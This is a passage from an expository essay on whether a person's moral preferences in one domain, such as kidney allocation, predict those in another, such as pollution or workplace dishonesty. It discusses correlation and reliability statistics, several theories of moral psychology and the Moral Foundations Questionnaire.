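# Do a person's moral preferences in one domain predict their preferences in another?

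## What the question means and how an answer is measured

A moral preference is a person's judgment or choice about what ought to be done, including how much weight they give one moral concern when it conflicts with another. Psychologists disagree about how consistent these preferences are across cases. Some think people apply a few stable values throughout, while others think people's judgments depend mostly on the details of each case. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who decides on another person's behalf (a relative, a doctor, perhaps an AI system) will eventually face a case on which that person never gave a view.

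Ruth, a hypothetical person, would give the only available kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, rather than the one who has waited longer. Closing a factory that pollutes a river would put 300 people out of work, and she would let it run for two more years. She would report a colleague who claimed small false expenses during a hard year at home. The question is whether someone who knows only her kidney choice could guess the other two better than they could for a stranger.

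The kidney case resembles those that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) put to 404 people over several sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They described each patient by eight features, including child dependants, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each participant made sixty choices per session, which was enough to estimate how heavily they weighed each feature. The estimates give a detailed picture of a person's views about kidneys, but most of the features, such as time on a waiting list, have no counterpart in the other two cases. Any preference that carries over would have to be more abstract, such as a readiness to put total benefit ahead of whose turn it is, or a tendency to be harsh towards people who brought their troubles on themselves.

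### What counts as a domain

Some researchers sort moral cases into domains by the concern at stake. Moral Foundations Theory, for instance, proposes separate concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, so all cases involving loyalty form one domain. Opinion surveys more often divide cases by issue, such as abortion, climate or capital punishment. A domain can also be a setting, such as a hospital or a workplace, with its own roles and rules.

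These ways of sorting cases produce different groupings. A surgeon who covers up a colleague's mistake is in the same setting as Ruth's kidney patients, but the concerns at stake (honesty, and loyalty to a colleague) are closer to those in the expenses case. So people who care a lot about loyalty could also care a lot about authority, even if their views about hospitals don't predict their views about offices. Cases that share both a concern and a setting can be divided further, for example by who is being lied to. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who thinks lying is wrong because they value honesty. If that value really structures their judgments, we would expect them to object to lies told to strangers, friends and colleagues alike.

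### Levels, rank order and principles

"Are people consistent across two domains?" can mean at least three things, and answering one version of the question does not answer the others. The first version asks whether people are, on average, equally strict in both domains. The second asks whether people who are stricter than others in one domain are also stricter than others in the other, which is called rank-order consistency. The third asks whether each person applies the same principle in both.

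The example of four invented people shows how much a comparison of average levels can differ from a comparison of rank order. Each person rates, from 0 to 10, how wrong it is to claim false expenses and to pollute a river. The table gives two possible sets of river ratings.

| | False expenses | Pollution, version 1 | Pollution, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 5 |
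| Chloe | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

In version 1, everyone judges pollution three points more harshly than expenses. The averages are far apart, but the order of the four people is the same, and anyone who knew the expenses ratings and the three-point gap could predict every pollution rating exactly. In version 2, the averages are identical but the order is reversed. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that people were consistent in version 2 and not in version 1.

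Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, makes the same point about personality over time. If everyone in a sample changes a lot, but equally and in the same direction, the measured stability is still a perfect 1.0. Something similar happens with moral judgments. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had two samples, of 130 and 327 adults, make 32 judgments across eight contexts known to shift how far people endorse utilitarian choices, meaning choices that aim for the best total outcome. People kept their standing relative to one another across the contexts. But all 32 judgments measured the same leaning, so the study falls far short of showing that views on kidneys correlate with views on rivers.

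Principles are harder to identify. Ruth might always choose whatever she thinks does the most good overall. She would then want the kidney to go to whoever would gain more years of life, the factory to stay open if mass unemployment would do more damage than two more years of dirty water, and the false expenses to be reported if tolerated fraud tends to spread. Her verdicts would look lenient in one case and harsh in another, even though her principle stayed the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see nothing objectionable in judging that one promise ought to be broken and another kept, if keeping the first would cause great harm. People can also reach the same verdict from different principles. Two people can both want the colleague reported, one because lying is wrong and the other because the firm is short of money, and they may disagree once the firm is rich.

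To study principles, researchers have to look at how a person's answers change when one feature of a case changes. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies*, which reports five studies with 1,218 participants, treats this sensitivity as a trait. The participants differed in how much worse they found it to cause harm actively than to allow it, to cause it directly than indirectly, and to cause it as a means than as a by-product. How strict a person is overall doesn't determine how sensitive they are to these distinctions. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* makes a related point about behaviour in general. Besides their average level, people have stable and distinctive patterns of acting differently in different situations. Ruth's combination of patience with factories and impatience with colleagues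 could be a durable fact about her, and averaging her answers would hide it.

Most of the available research is about rank order, probably because it takes only two scores per person to study.

### From a correlation to a percentage

The usual measure of rank-order consistency is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, one restates each person's score in each domain as a distance from the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), multiplies each person's two numbers together, and averages the products over everybody. The result lies between -1 and 1. Version 1 in the table above has r = 1, version 2 has r = -1, and 0 would mean that scores in one domain are no guide to scores in the other, at least along a straight line. (Strictly, r responds to the distances between people as well as to their order, but in this research the two rarely come apart by much.)

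The square of r is the share of variance that one measure explains in the other. At r = 0.3 that is 9%, which sounds like almost nothing, yet psychologists often use a rule of thumb that calls 0.3 a "medium" correlation. A reader can't easily tell from either description how often a guess about Ruth would be right.

A more tangible figure is the chance that a person who is above the median in one domain is also above it in the other. If the scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution in both domains jointly, that chance is

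P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Plot everyone's two scores as a cloud of points, with one line at each median; the lines cut the cloud into four parts. When r is 0 the cloud is round and the parts are equal. When r is positive the cloud is elongated, and if one squeezes it back into a circle the two median lines tilt towards each other. The people who are on the same side in both domains then fill two opposite wedges that make up 1 - arccos(r)/π of the circle, which is the same quantity as P.

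| r | Variance explained | Chance of being on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.66 | 44% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, illustrate the conversion with the heights of fathers and sons. These correlate at 0.4 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896, which means that a taller-than-average father has a 63% chance of having a taller-than-average son. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives an equivalent reading for pairs, in which if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. Critics of personality traits used to cite 0.4 as roughly the ceiling on how well traits predict behaviour, but a personality textbook from W. W. Norton says that a correlation of that size is more impressive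 than people sometimes recognise. Predictions based on it are better than a coin toss but still wrong about more than one person in three.

The percentage treats a person slightly above the median like a person far above it, although guesses about extreme people are more likely to be right. Liu and colleagues therefore generalise the calculation to cut-offs other than the average. By the same mathematics, if r is 0.3 and Ruth is stricter than 93% of people about expenses, the chance that she is stricter than the median about pollution is about 68%, compared with 60% for someone picked at random from those stricter than the median about expenses. The normality assumption also fits some moral questions badly, because answers often pile up at one end of the scale.

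Being on the same side of the median is also different from giving the same verdict. If 95% of people would condemn false expenses, someone who knows nothing about Ruth can guess that she would too, with a 95% chance of being right. The average level of condemnation in the new domain may well predict her yes-or-no verdict better than everything she has said in the old one.

*The Measurement of Individual Consistency* (Asendorpf, 1990) argues that psychologists often misread a correlation, which describes a group, as the consistency of each person in it. The later Asendorpf article shows two samples of six people with the same averages, spread and correlation between two occasions (0.49). In one sample, four people change in parallel and two do not, while in the other everyone deviates a little. A moderate correlation between moral domains could likewise come from a population in which everyone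 is moderately consistent, or from a mixture of people with very consistent views and people with very inconsistent ones. Researchers can score each person's consistency as 1 - (z₁ - z₂)²/2, where z₁ and z₂ are the person's standardised scores in the two domains. Someone who holds the same relative position in both scores 1, and the average over the whole sample is exactly the correlation, r.

### People who disagree with themselves

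Ruth might choose the other patient if she saw the same kidney case next week. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney cases twice in every session and found that people changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the case involved more trade-offs. If Ruth's earlier answer doesn't perfectly predict her next answer to the same case, her answer about something else is unlikely to do so.

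Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same questions on two occasions. For sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average of 0.66 over about a week. Many test designers treat 0.70 as adequate, though that is only a convention. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to 73% in the table, which seems the fairest benchmark for the results that follow. A cross-domain result of 60%, which looks poor compared with 100%, looks a good deal better compared with 73%.

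Random wobble in the answers pulls a correlation towards zero, because part of each score has nothing to do with the person's lasting views. Charles Spearman worked out the correction in 1904:

r_true = r_observed / √(rel_x × rel_y)

Here rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines reliability as the proportion of the observed variance that is not measurement error. Suppose views on transplants and views on pollution correlate at 0.30, and each measure has a reliability of 0.66. Dividing 0.30 by the square root of 0.66 × 0.66, which is 0.66, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.45. The chance that someone above the median on one measure is also above the median on the other then rises from 60% to 65%.

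Which figure matters depends on the question. A psychologist who asks whether one underlying outlook shapes both sets of views should look at the corrected figure, 0.45, because the wobble in people's answers is measurement error. Schumacker writes that the correction can show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things have little to do with each other. But it doesn't make the measures better at predicting. Someone who must predict Ruth's answer about pollution from her answers about transplants has to use 0.30, because her actual answers include the error that the corrected figure removes.

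The correction can also mislead. It assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, and when they are not, it sometimes produces impossible values above 1. When reliability is estimated by retesting, a changed answer may also reflect a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes that come from reflection or new values from changes that come from tiredness or inattention, but the formula treats both as error. Researchers keep the gap between sessions short partly for this reason, but some participants may then remember their earlier answers, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is.

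### Many questions, and questions that look alike

Another way to reduce the noise is to ask more questions and average the answers, because the quirks of individual questions tend to cancel out, leaving mostly what the questions share. If each pair of questions within a domain correlates at r₁, the reliability of an average of k questions is k·r₁ / (1 + (k - 1)·r₁). With r₁ = 0.3, one question has a reliability of 0.30 and an average of ten has a reliability of about 0.81.

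The number of questions can change the observed correlation a lot. If the true correlation between two domains is again 0.45, one question in each domain would give an observed correlation of about 0.14, and ten in each would give about 0.36, even though the same people hold the same views. The "near-perfect consistency" that Helzer and colleagues report for aggregated moral decisions depends heavily on the aggregation. Results from long questionnaires and single questions are not comparable without adjusting for the number of questions.

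It also matters for prediction, because real decisions tend to come one at a time. In this example, answers to ten questions about transplants would correlate with a single decision about a river at about 0.22, or 57% on the median measure. Asking Ruth a hundred more questions about transplants would barely raise that correlation, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the river question itself and from the difference between the domains. Asking her questions from several domains might predict the decision better.

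An average can also suggest more unity than there is, because researchers can compute one whether or not its parts predict each other. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, compare overall morality with socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education, occupation and wealth without assuming that a hidden quantity causes all four. Likewise, purity, fairness, loyalty and compassion could in principle all count towards a person's overall moral score without correlating with one another.

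Random variation in people's answers makes correlations too small, but similarities between questions can make them too large. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and some choose the ends of the scale while others stay near the middle. If two questionnaires share a format, these habits will affect answers to both. Shared wording has a similar effect. If a loyalty scale and an authority scale both ask about "respect", part of their correlation may come from people's reaction to the word.

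Researchers dispute how large this effect is. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, combine seven reviews, mostly from business research and the social sciences, and find that on average 41% of the variance in answers reflects what researchers meant to measure, 24% the method of measuring it, and 33% random error. In the worst case, where all of that 24% came from one habit of answering that two scales shared, the scales would correlate at 0.24 even if the underlying views were unrelated. Podsakoff and colleagues point out that method effects can also shrink a correlation or leave it unchanged, and they acknowledge that other researchers think the problem is exaggerated. They add that the bias also distorts reliability estimates, so Spearman's correction can be too large or too small.

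Question format and the habit of agreeing affect answers less when the questions are about political issues. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that, on average, 76% of the variance in answers is valid and 23% is random error, which leaves about 1% for those two effects. Questions about abortion or taxes are probably closer to Ruth's cases than questions about supportive bosses are. Broad statements such as "loyalty matters to me", which much of the research on moral concerns relies on, could fall anywhere between the two. A correlation of 0.3 between two such scales on the same page is therefore weaker evidence than one of 0.3 between a questionnaire and a choice that costs the person money.

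## Why moral views might or might not carry over between domains

Psychologists have several theories of how people make moral judgments, and each implies something about which views go together. But the number of mechanisms in the mind doesn't determine the number of ways in which people differ. Arms and legs are different limbs, but people with long arms tend to have long legs, so measuring one helps to predict the other. Likewise, someone could have separate mental mechanisms for loyalty and authority and still be strict about both, perhaps because they grew up in a strict home. Conversely, everyone could judge by a single standard, such as harm, and their disagreements about rivers could still be unrelated to their disagreements about kidneys.

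### One way of reasoning, or one set of values

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of moral development, held the most unified view of morality. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, quote his view that virtue is ultimately one thing, justice. He thought that children discover justice by practising taking each other's perspectives. In his account, they overvalue authority and group loyalty at one stage along the way, and some later accept these only so far as they promote justice. Kohlberg also claimed that each stage forms a "structured whole", meaning that a person reasons in the same way about very different dilemmas.

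The claim is mainly about how people reason, and much less about what they conclude. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether he should. If Kohlberg was right, Ruth's reasoning about kidneys should score at the same stage as her reasoning about the factory, apart from measurement error. But knowing her stage might not be enough to predict whether she would close the factory. Researchers who later tested the claim therefore compared the reasons the same people gave in different settings.

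In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals" that people rank by importance. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, while an attitude is about one particular thing. Schwartz groups specific values under ten basic ones, such as security, achievement, benevolence (concern for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

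People can have stable values without their opinions correlating across domains, because, as Schwartz also holds, most decisions involve several values at once. Going to church may serve tradition and conformity but conflict with pleasure and independence, and what a person does depends on how much each value matters to them and how relevant it is to the decision. Suppose that people's strictness about false expenses equals their concern for honesty minus their compassion for the colleague, and their strictness about the factory equals their concern for nature minus their compassion for the workers. If the three values vary independently across people, with the same spread, and there is no random error, the two kinds of strictness correlate at 0.5. Now suppose that closing the factory would eliminate no jobs, and that a poor village drinks from the river. Compassion then adds to strictness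 about pollution, and the correlation becomes -0.5, even though nobody's values have changed.

So a weak correlation between two issues is poor evidence against stable values, unless we know which values each issue involves. The ten basic values may also be too broad to predict choices in cases like Ruth's. Schwartz lists being honest, loyal and forgiving under benevolence. In the expenses case, honesty is a reason to report the colleague, while loyalty and forgiveness are reasons not to, so we couldn't predict Ruth's choice from a high benevolence score.

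Inferring values from opinions is harder still. Schwartz calls it hazardous because several values can lie behind one opinion, and he thinks finding any underlying pattern, if there is one, would take a large number of questions across many domains. He gives the example of a short questionnaire that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by asking what their country's main goals should be. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", which was supposed to reveal the same value, the number of materialists changed substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

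### One standard, but different victims

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think that everyone bases moral judgments on harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), they define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim, and they argue that an act seems more wrong the more it seems to fit this template. They think people disagree because they perceive different agents, damage or victims.

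Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, attribute moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is a victim. One person may picture undocumented immigrants as families in danger and consider long detention at the border cruel. Another may picture violent criminals and think a lax border exposes citizens to harm. The second person may also believe that a four-week-old fetus can be a victim, and oppose abortion for the same kind of reason that the first opposes detention. Both want to protect the vulnerable, so we can't infer from either person's view on immigration a general level of concern about harm that would carry over to abortion.

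People's views of who is vulnerable should carry over between domains. Womick and colleagues asked about 900 Americans how vulnerable various targets were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. Ratings of the environment (rainforests, reefs, the Earth) correlated at 0.54 with ratings of marginalised groups (undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people). Ratings of the powerful (authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders) correlated at 0.31 with ratings of God, Jesus and the Bible. Correlations between the first pair of categories and the second were only 0.01 to 0.10. Someone who rates the environment as more vulnerable than most people do has a 68% chance of doing the same for marginalised groups, but only a slightly above 50% chance of doing so for the powerful.

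Political orientation only partly explains why people's ratings of different targets correlate. Conservatism correlated at -0.36 with ratings of the environment and at -0.47 with ratings of marginalised groups. If politics were the only link between the two sets of ratings, they would correlate at about 0.17 (the product of those figures), but they correlated at 0.54. By the same reasoning, ratings of marginalised groups and of the powerful should correlate at about -0.14, but they correlated at 0.10. Perhaps some people see more vulnerability in every target, or they may just pick higher numbers, since they answer the same three questions about each one.

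The dyadic account is also not the only one that fits the results. Schwartz's value of universalism covers both nature and the welfare of all people, so his theory would also predict the link between the environment and marginalised groups. Vulnerability ratings are also not moral judgments. When Womick and colleagues used the ratings to predict how wrong people found specific acts, the ratings explained 2 to 10 percentage points of variance beyond politics and general moral concerns.

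In another of their studies, 396 Americans gave the Bible and the flag an average vulnerability of 2.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete and 4.60 for small children. But they rated the Bible and the flag at only 1.40 for being alive, against 1.06 for the pan and the concrete, so many of them probably used "vulnerable" more loosely for these objects than for a living victim. Schein and Gray think that judging an act wrong also makes people see harm in it. If so, a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation can't show which came first. Experiments by Womick and colleagues, in which changing people's assumptions about vulnerability changed their moral judgments, are better evidence that the assumptions affect the judgments.

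### Separate concerns, relationships and goods

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, divides social judgments into moral, conventional and personal ones. Hitting a classmate is a moral matter, wearing the school uniform is a convention, and choosing one's friends is personal. To test whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, researchers ask them whether a rule applies everywhere and how they would justify it. If Turiel is right, people will justify rules they regard as moral by appealing to harm, justice or rights, and rules they regard as conventional by appealing to local custom or the smooth running of an institution. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) reports that answers about typical moral and conventional violations differed systematically in the early studies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional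 Distinction* describes continuing debate about whether the distinction exists and how much it matters.

Those early findings are about average levels, so the people who are strictest about hitting could still be the strictest about the dress code. But Turiel's division suggests that strictness should carry over less well from moral to conventional matters than from one moral matter to another, and that prediction will be hardest when people classify an issue differently. If Ruth regards abortion as a personal matter, her strictness about lying may not help predict her view of it, but the two could be connected in someone who regards both as moral matters.

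Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into several kinds of concern, called foundations. Graham and colleagues compare these to taste receptors, because the tongue has only a few kinds and the world's cuisines stimulate them in different combinations. They think evolution prepared people to learn the foundations, which then develop to different degrees in different cultures, and they say they do not know how many there are. The theory implies that a person's views in different settings should be correlated when they involve the same foundation, so someone who values loyalty in the army should tend to value it in the office.

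Womick and colleagues object that the foundations overlap too much to be separate mechanisms, citing a correlation of 0.88 between loyalty and authority. But separate mechanisms can develop together, as arms and legs do. Still, with a correlation that high, a person's authority score adds little once you know their loyalty score. Their other objection seems more damaging for prediction. The standard loyalty questions are about patriotism and the authority questions are about traditional authorities, and Womick and colleagues cite evidence that liberals favor obedience more when the authority is an environmentalist. The loyalty score may therefore mostly measure loyalty to one's country, and it might not predict who covers up for a colleague.

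Rai and Fiske (2011) argue in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* that the relationship between people determines what they owe each other. They propose four motives. Unity means caring for one's group according to need, hierarchy means respecting rank, equality means even shares and taking turns, and proportionality means rewards that match contributions. Two friends can use all four without feeling any contradiction. They lend each other records freely, the only one who understands a job gives the other orders, they split the petrol money evenly, and one sells the other a bicycle at the market price. The same act can be right in one relationship and wrong in another, and even between these friends, charging for the records would be an insult although charging for the bicycle is not.

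Rai and Fiske hold that people share the four motives but differ in where they apply them. Ruth might think of her office as a marketplace and see the false expenses as payment for work that her colleague never did. Someone who thinks of the office as a family might see a colleague in need. If each of them applied the same model to a sports club, their views about the office would predict their views about the club. But a researcher needs to find out which model a person is using before seeing the verdict, because otherwise the researcher can explain almost any verdict afterwards.

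Two writers outside psychology make a similar claim about goods. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules, depending on what the goods mean to the people who share them. In his view, medical care should go to those who need it and public office to those who are qualified, and money should buy neither votes nor offices. The economist James Tobin suggested in 1970 that people who tolerate large differences in income may still want certain goods, such as medical care, to be distributed more equally than the ability to pay for them. He called this specific egalitarianism.

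Walzer was arguing about justice. Neither claim by itself implies a low correlation, even if everyone objects more to unequal health care than to unequal pay. The correlation falls only if people differ in where they draw the boundaries or in how much a boundary matters to them.

The table gives a rough reading of what five of these accounts imply about three pairs of views. It omits Kohlberg and Turiel because their theories imply little about these verdicts themselves.

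| | Shielding a dishonest colleague, and condemning flag burning | Condemning river pollution, and condemning the detention of immigrants | Objecting to unequal pay, and objecting to unequal access to surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values | Weak link: loyalty to people one knows and concern for national order are different values | Clear link, through universalism | Clear link, through equality |
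| Moral foundations | Clear link, through loyalty | Some link, through care | Clear link, through fairness |
| Dyadic morality | Weak link: the victims differ | Clear link: the same people tend to see both victims as vulnerable | Depends on whether the low-paid and the untreated seem equally vulnerable |
| Relationship models | Link among people who treat both office and nation as a close group | Depends on whom people count as part of their group | Link among people who apply the same model to both |
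| Separate spheres | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Possibly weak link, with stronger objections to unequal surgery |

The first and third pairs are the most useful for choosing between the accounts. A strong correlation in the second would please nearly everyone.

### Is it inconsistent to judge domains differently?

Suppose Ruth thinks a hospital should draw lots when two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney, but that it would be absurd to choose surgeons by lot. Her views differ by domain, and one might suspect that she hasn't thought them through.

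Many philosophers hold that moral judgments are universalizable, an idea that R. M. Hare made central to his ethics in the 1950s and 1960s. Someone who judges that drawing lots is fair in one case must judge the same in every case that is alike in the relevant respects. So if Ruth judges kidneys and jobs differently, she must be able to point to a difference between them that she would accept whoever stood to gain from it. This requirement is fairly weak on its own, since any two cases differ in many ways, but it still constrains her because the difference she picks also has implications for how she should judge other cases.

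Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, is a way of working out those consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call it the most widely used method of testing moral theories against judgments about cases. A person goes back and forth between judgments and principles, revising whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. Ruth might begin with the principle that lots are fair when the candidates' claims are equal. That principle fits both of her views, because the patients would benefit equally and surgeons usually differ in skill. But it also implies that the hospital should draw lots between two equally skilled surgeons. If that still seems wrong to her, she has to give up the judgment or the principle.

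She might say instead that jobs are different because other people depend on who gets them. But other people can depend on patients too, so if one of the two patients has three small children, her new principle counts against drawing lots for the kidney. If she thinks the hospital should ignore the children, she needs another principle, perhaps that a hospital owes its patients equal concern regardless of their use to others, while an employer owes applicants only a fair assessment of how well they would do the job. This principle fits the kidney cases and explains why surgeons of unequal skill shouldn't draw lots. But it gives her no reason to object to lots between equally skilled surgeons, so she may decide that her objection was just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

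Ruth's position is close to Walzer's, with one rule for medical care and another for jobs. Rai and Fiske would describe her views in a similar way, since they place coin flips under equality and reward for merit under proportionality. But the fact that people apply different models to hospitals and workplaces doesn't show that they should, so Ruth's two rules need a better defence than common practice. Critics of Walzer, including Ronald Dworkin, made the related objection that if justice depends on what goods mean in a particular society, a caste society could count as just by its own standards.

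Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would question whether she needs rules at all. He argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I find out that you stole it from the library. Similarly, drawing lots ignores the differences between people, which could count in its favour with the kidney, because nobody's life is treated as worth more than anyone else's, but against it with the job, because it ignores what the applicants can do.

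A defender of principles can reply that these examples only call for longer principles, such as "return what you borrowed to its rightful owner". Dancy answers that nothing guarantees the list of qualifications ever ends. Neither side has to think Ruth inconsistent, though. A particularist can accept that two cases with no relevant difference call for the same verdict, and the defender of principles can accept that kidneys and jobs differ. The disagreement matters more for predicting her views. If Ruth follows a principle that can be written down, someone who knows her answers about kidneys and surgeons might be able to work out her answer about school places. If Dancy is right, that person can still rely on tendencies (most borrowed books should go back to the lender), but a new domain may always contain something that reverses the effect of a familiar feature.

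### Telling principle from noise

A person who judges two domains differently may have a reason for it, or may have been tired when answering one set of questions. One check is to ask again. It isn't enough that each verdict is fairly stable, because the thing to be explained is the gap between them, and gaps are less reliable than the scores they come from. If two standardised measures have the same reliability, rel, and correlate at r, and their random errors are unrelated, the reliability of a person's gap is

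rel_gap = (rel - r) / (1 - r)

If the scores in each domain have a reliability of 0.66 and correlate at 0.30, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.51, so about half the variation in people's gaps is noise. If the correlation is 0.50, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.32. This happens because subtracting one score from the other removes what the two domains share but leaves the errors in both. We would need many questions in each domain, or several sessions, to say with any confidence that Ruth is harsher about expenses than about pollution, relative to other people.

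A stable gap can still be arbitrary, since prejudices and reactions to a particular wording are often stable too. Asking people why they judge the cases differently can help, but their answers also need checking. Rai and Fiske don't expect people to be able to explain the motives behind their judgments, and other psychologists think that people make up much of their moral reasoning afterwards to justify their judgments. So whether someone can give a good reason for a difference doesn't prove whether it is principled or noise. It seems better to test the reason by using it to predict another judgment. If Ruth says that drawing lots for jobs is wrong because patients would suffer under a bad surgeon, she should object less when the job is one in which a bad worker would harm nobody else. If she objects just as much, the reason she gave probably has little effect on her judgment.

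People also seldom seem to have a reason when they change their verdict about a single case. In the third session of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes between sessions. If the other changes had been considered, they would probably have lasted, but people who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. This suggests that a single pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence of a principle, but the study repeated the same dilemmas, so it doesn't show that differences between domains are equally arbitrary.

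Researchers can also show people their two verdicts side by side and ask whether they want to keep both. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some people gave up a judgment when they realised that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. Someone who sees the conflict, considers the best argument against treating the cases differently and still wants to do so has a much better claim to a principled view than someone who never noticed it. But people may also defend both answers to avoid looking foolish, especially since people tend to see leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also note. Asking again some weeks later, without reminding them of their answers, would help to show whether that was their only reason.

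## General moral questionnaires and opinions on particular issues

If people have a general moral outlook, their answers to broad questions about right and wrong should help predict their opinions on particular issues, such as abortion or immigration. Researchers have mostly tested this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which measures how much a person cares about each of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory.

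### How the questionnaire works

The standard version has thirty questions, six for each foundation, in two formats. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they make a moral decision. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* gives the example of "whether or not someone acted unfairly", rated from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, people say how strongly they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", which counts towards loyalty. A person's score for each of the five foundations is the average of their six answers.

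Ruth might score above 4 for care and fairness and below 2 for everything else, which would be a rather extreme version of a liberal profile, in the American sense. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Jonathan Haidt, one of the founders of moral foundations theory, gives a table based on 28,596 people, mostly Americans, who answered a longer version of the questionnaire in 2008. The table compares the reliability of the standard six questions per foundation with that of a shortened set of two. Reliability here means internal consistency, or how closely people's answers to the questions about one foundation correlate.

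| | Reliability, six questions | Reliability, two questions | Correlation with conservatism, six questions | Correlation with conservatism, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.50 | -0.29 | -0.19 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.47 | -0.43 | -0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Authority | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Shorter scales are noisier, which should weaken their correlations, but loyalty's correlation with conservatism fell by more than noise can explain. By Spearman's formula, the lower reliability should have reduced it from 0.43 to about 0.36, but it fell to 0.18. The two remaining questions are both in the relevance format, and one asks whether an action affected the person's group. The full scale also includes statements like the one about national history, and these may account for much of the link between loyalty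 and conservatism. This fits Womick and colleagues' complaint that the loyalty score mostly measures patriotism.

People's scores also change when they retake the questionnaire. Jesse Graham and colleagues, who published the thirty-question version in 2011, reported retest reliabilities of 0.68 to 0.82 for the five foundations. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues found lower reliabilities in 2019, from 0.46 to 0.75. Someone who scored above the median on a foundation would have a 74 to 81% chance of doing so again based on the first set of figures, and a 65 to 77% chance based on the second. Some of the scores are therefore more stable than answers to sacrificial dilemmas (0.66), and some are less. A score with a reliability of 0.46 can't be expected to correlate with an opinion at more than about 0.68 (the square root of 0.46), even if the underlying concern completely determined that opinion.

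The questionnaire is often less reliable among people other than the English-speaking internet users on whom its designers mostly tested it. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports internal reliabilities below 0.53 for every foundation in a twenty-question Dutch version. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, cite a reliability as low as 0.24 for loyalty in the original questionnaire.

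### How many separate concerns there are

The five scores overlap. Researchers often combine care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Political differences explain only part of the overlap. If conservatism were the only link between loyalty and authority, the two would correlate at about 0.23, based on the figures in Haidt's table. Womick and colleagues cite a much higher correlation, 0.88, from a different sample.

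Some of the overlap comes from the format. Haidt notes that some people give high ratings to everything in the relevance half of the questionnaire. In the longer version, the twenty relevance questions have a reliability of 0.85 when treated as a single scale. This implies an average correlation of about 0.22 between pairs of questions, most of which are about different foundations. The same calculation gives about 0.12 for the twenty agreement statements. Two questions about the same foundation correlate at roughly 0.32, so a good part of the agreement between relevance ratings seems unrelated to any particular foundation. It could reflect a general moral seriousness, but a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern.

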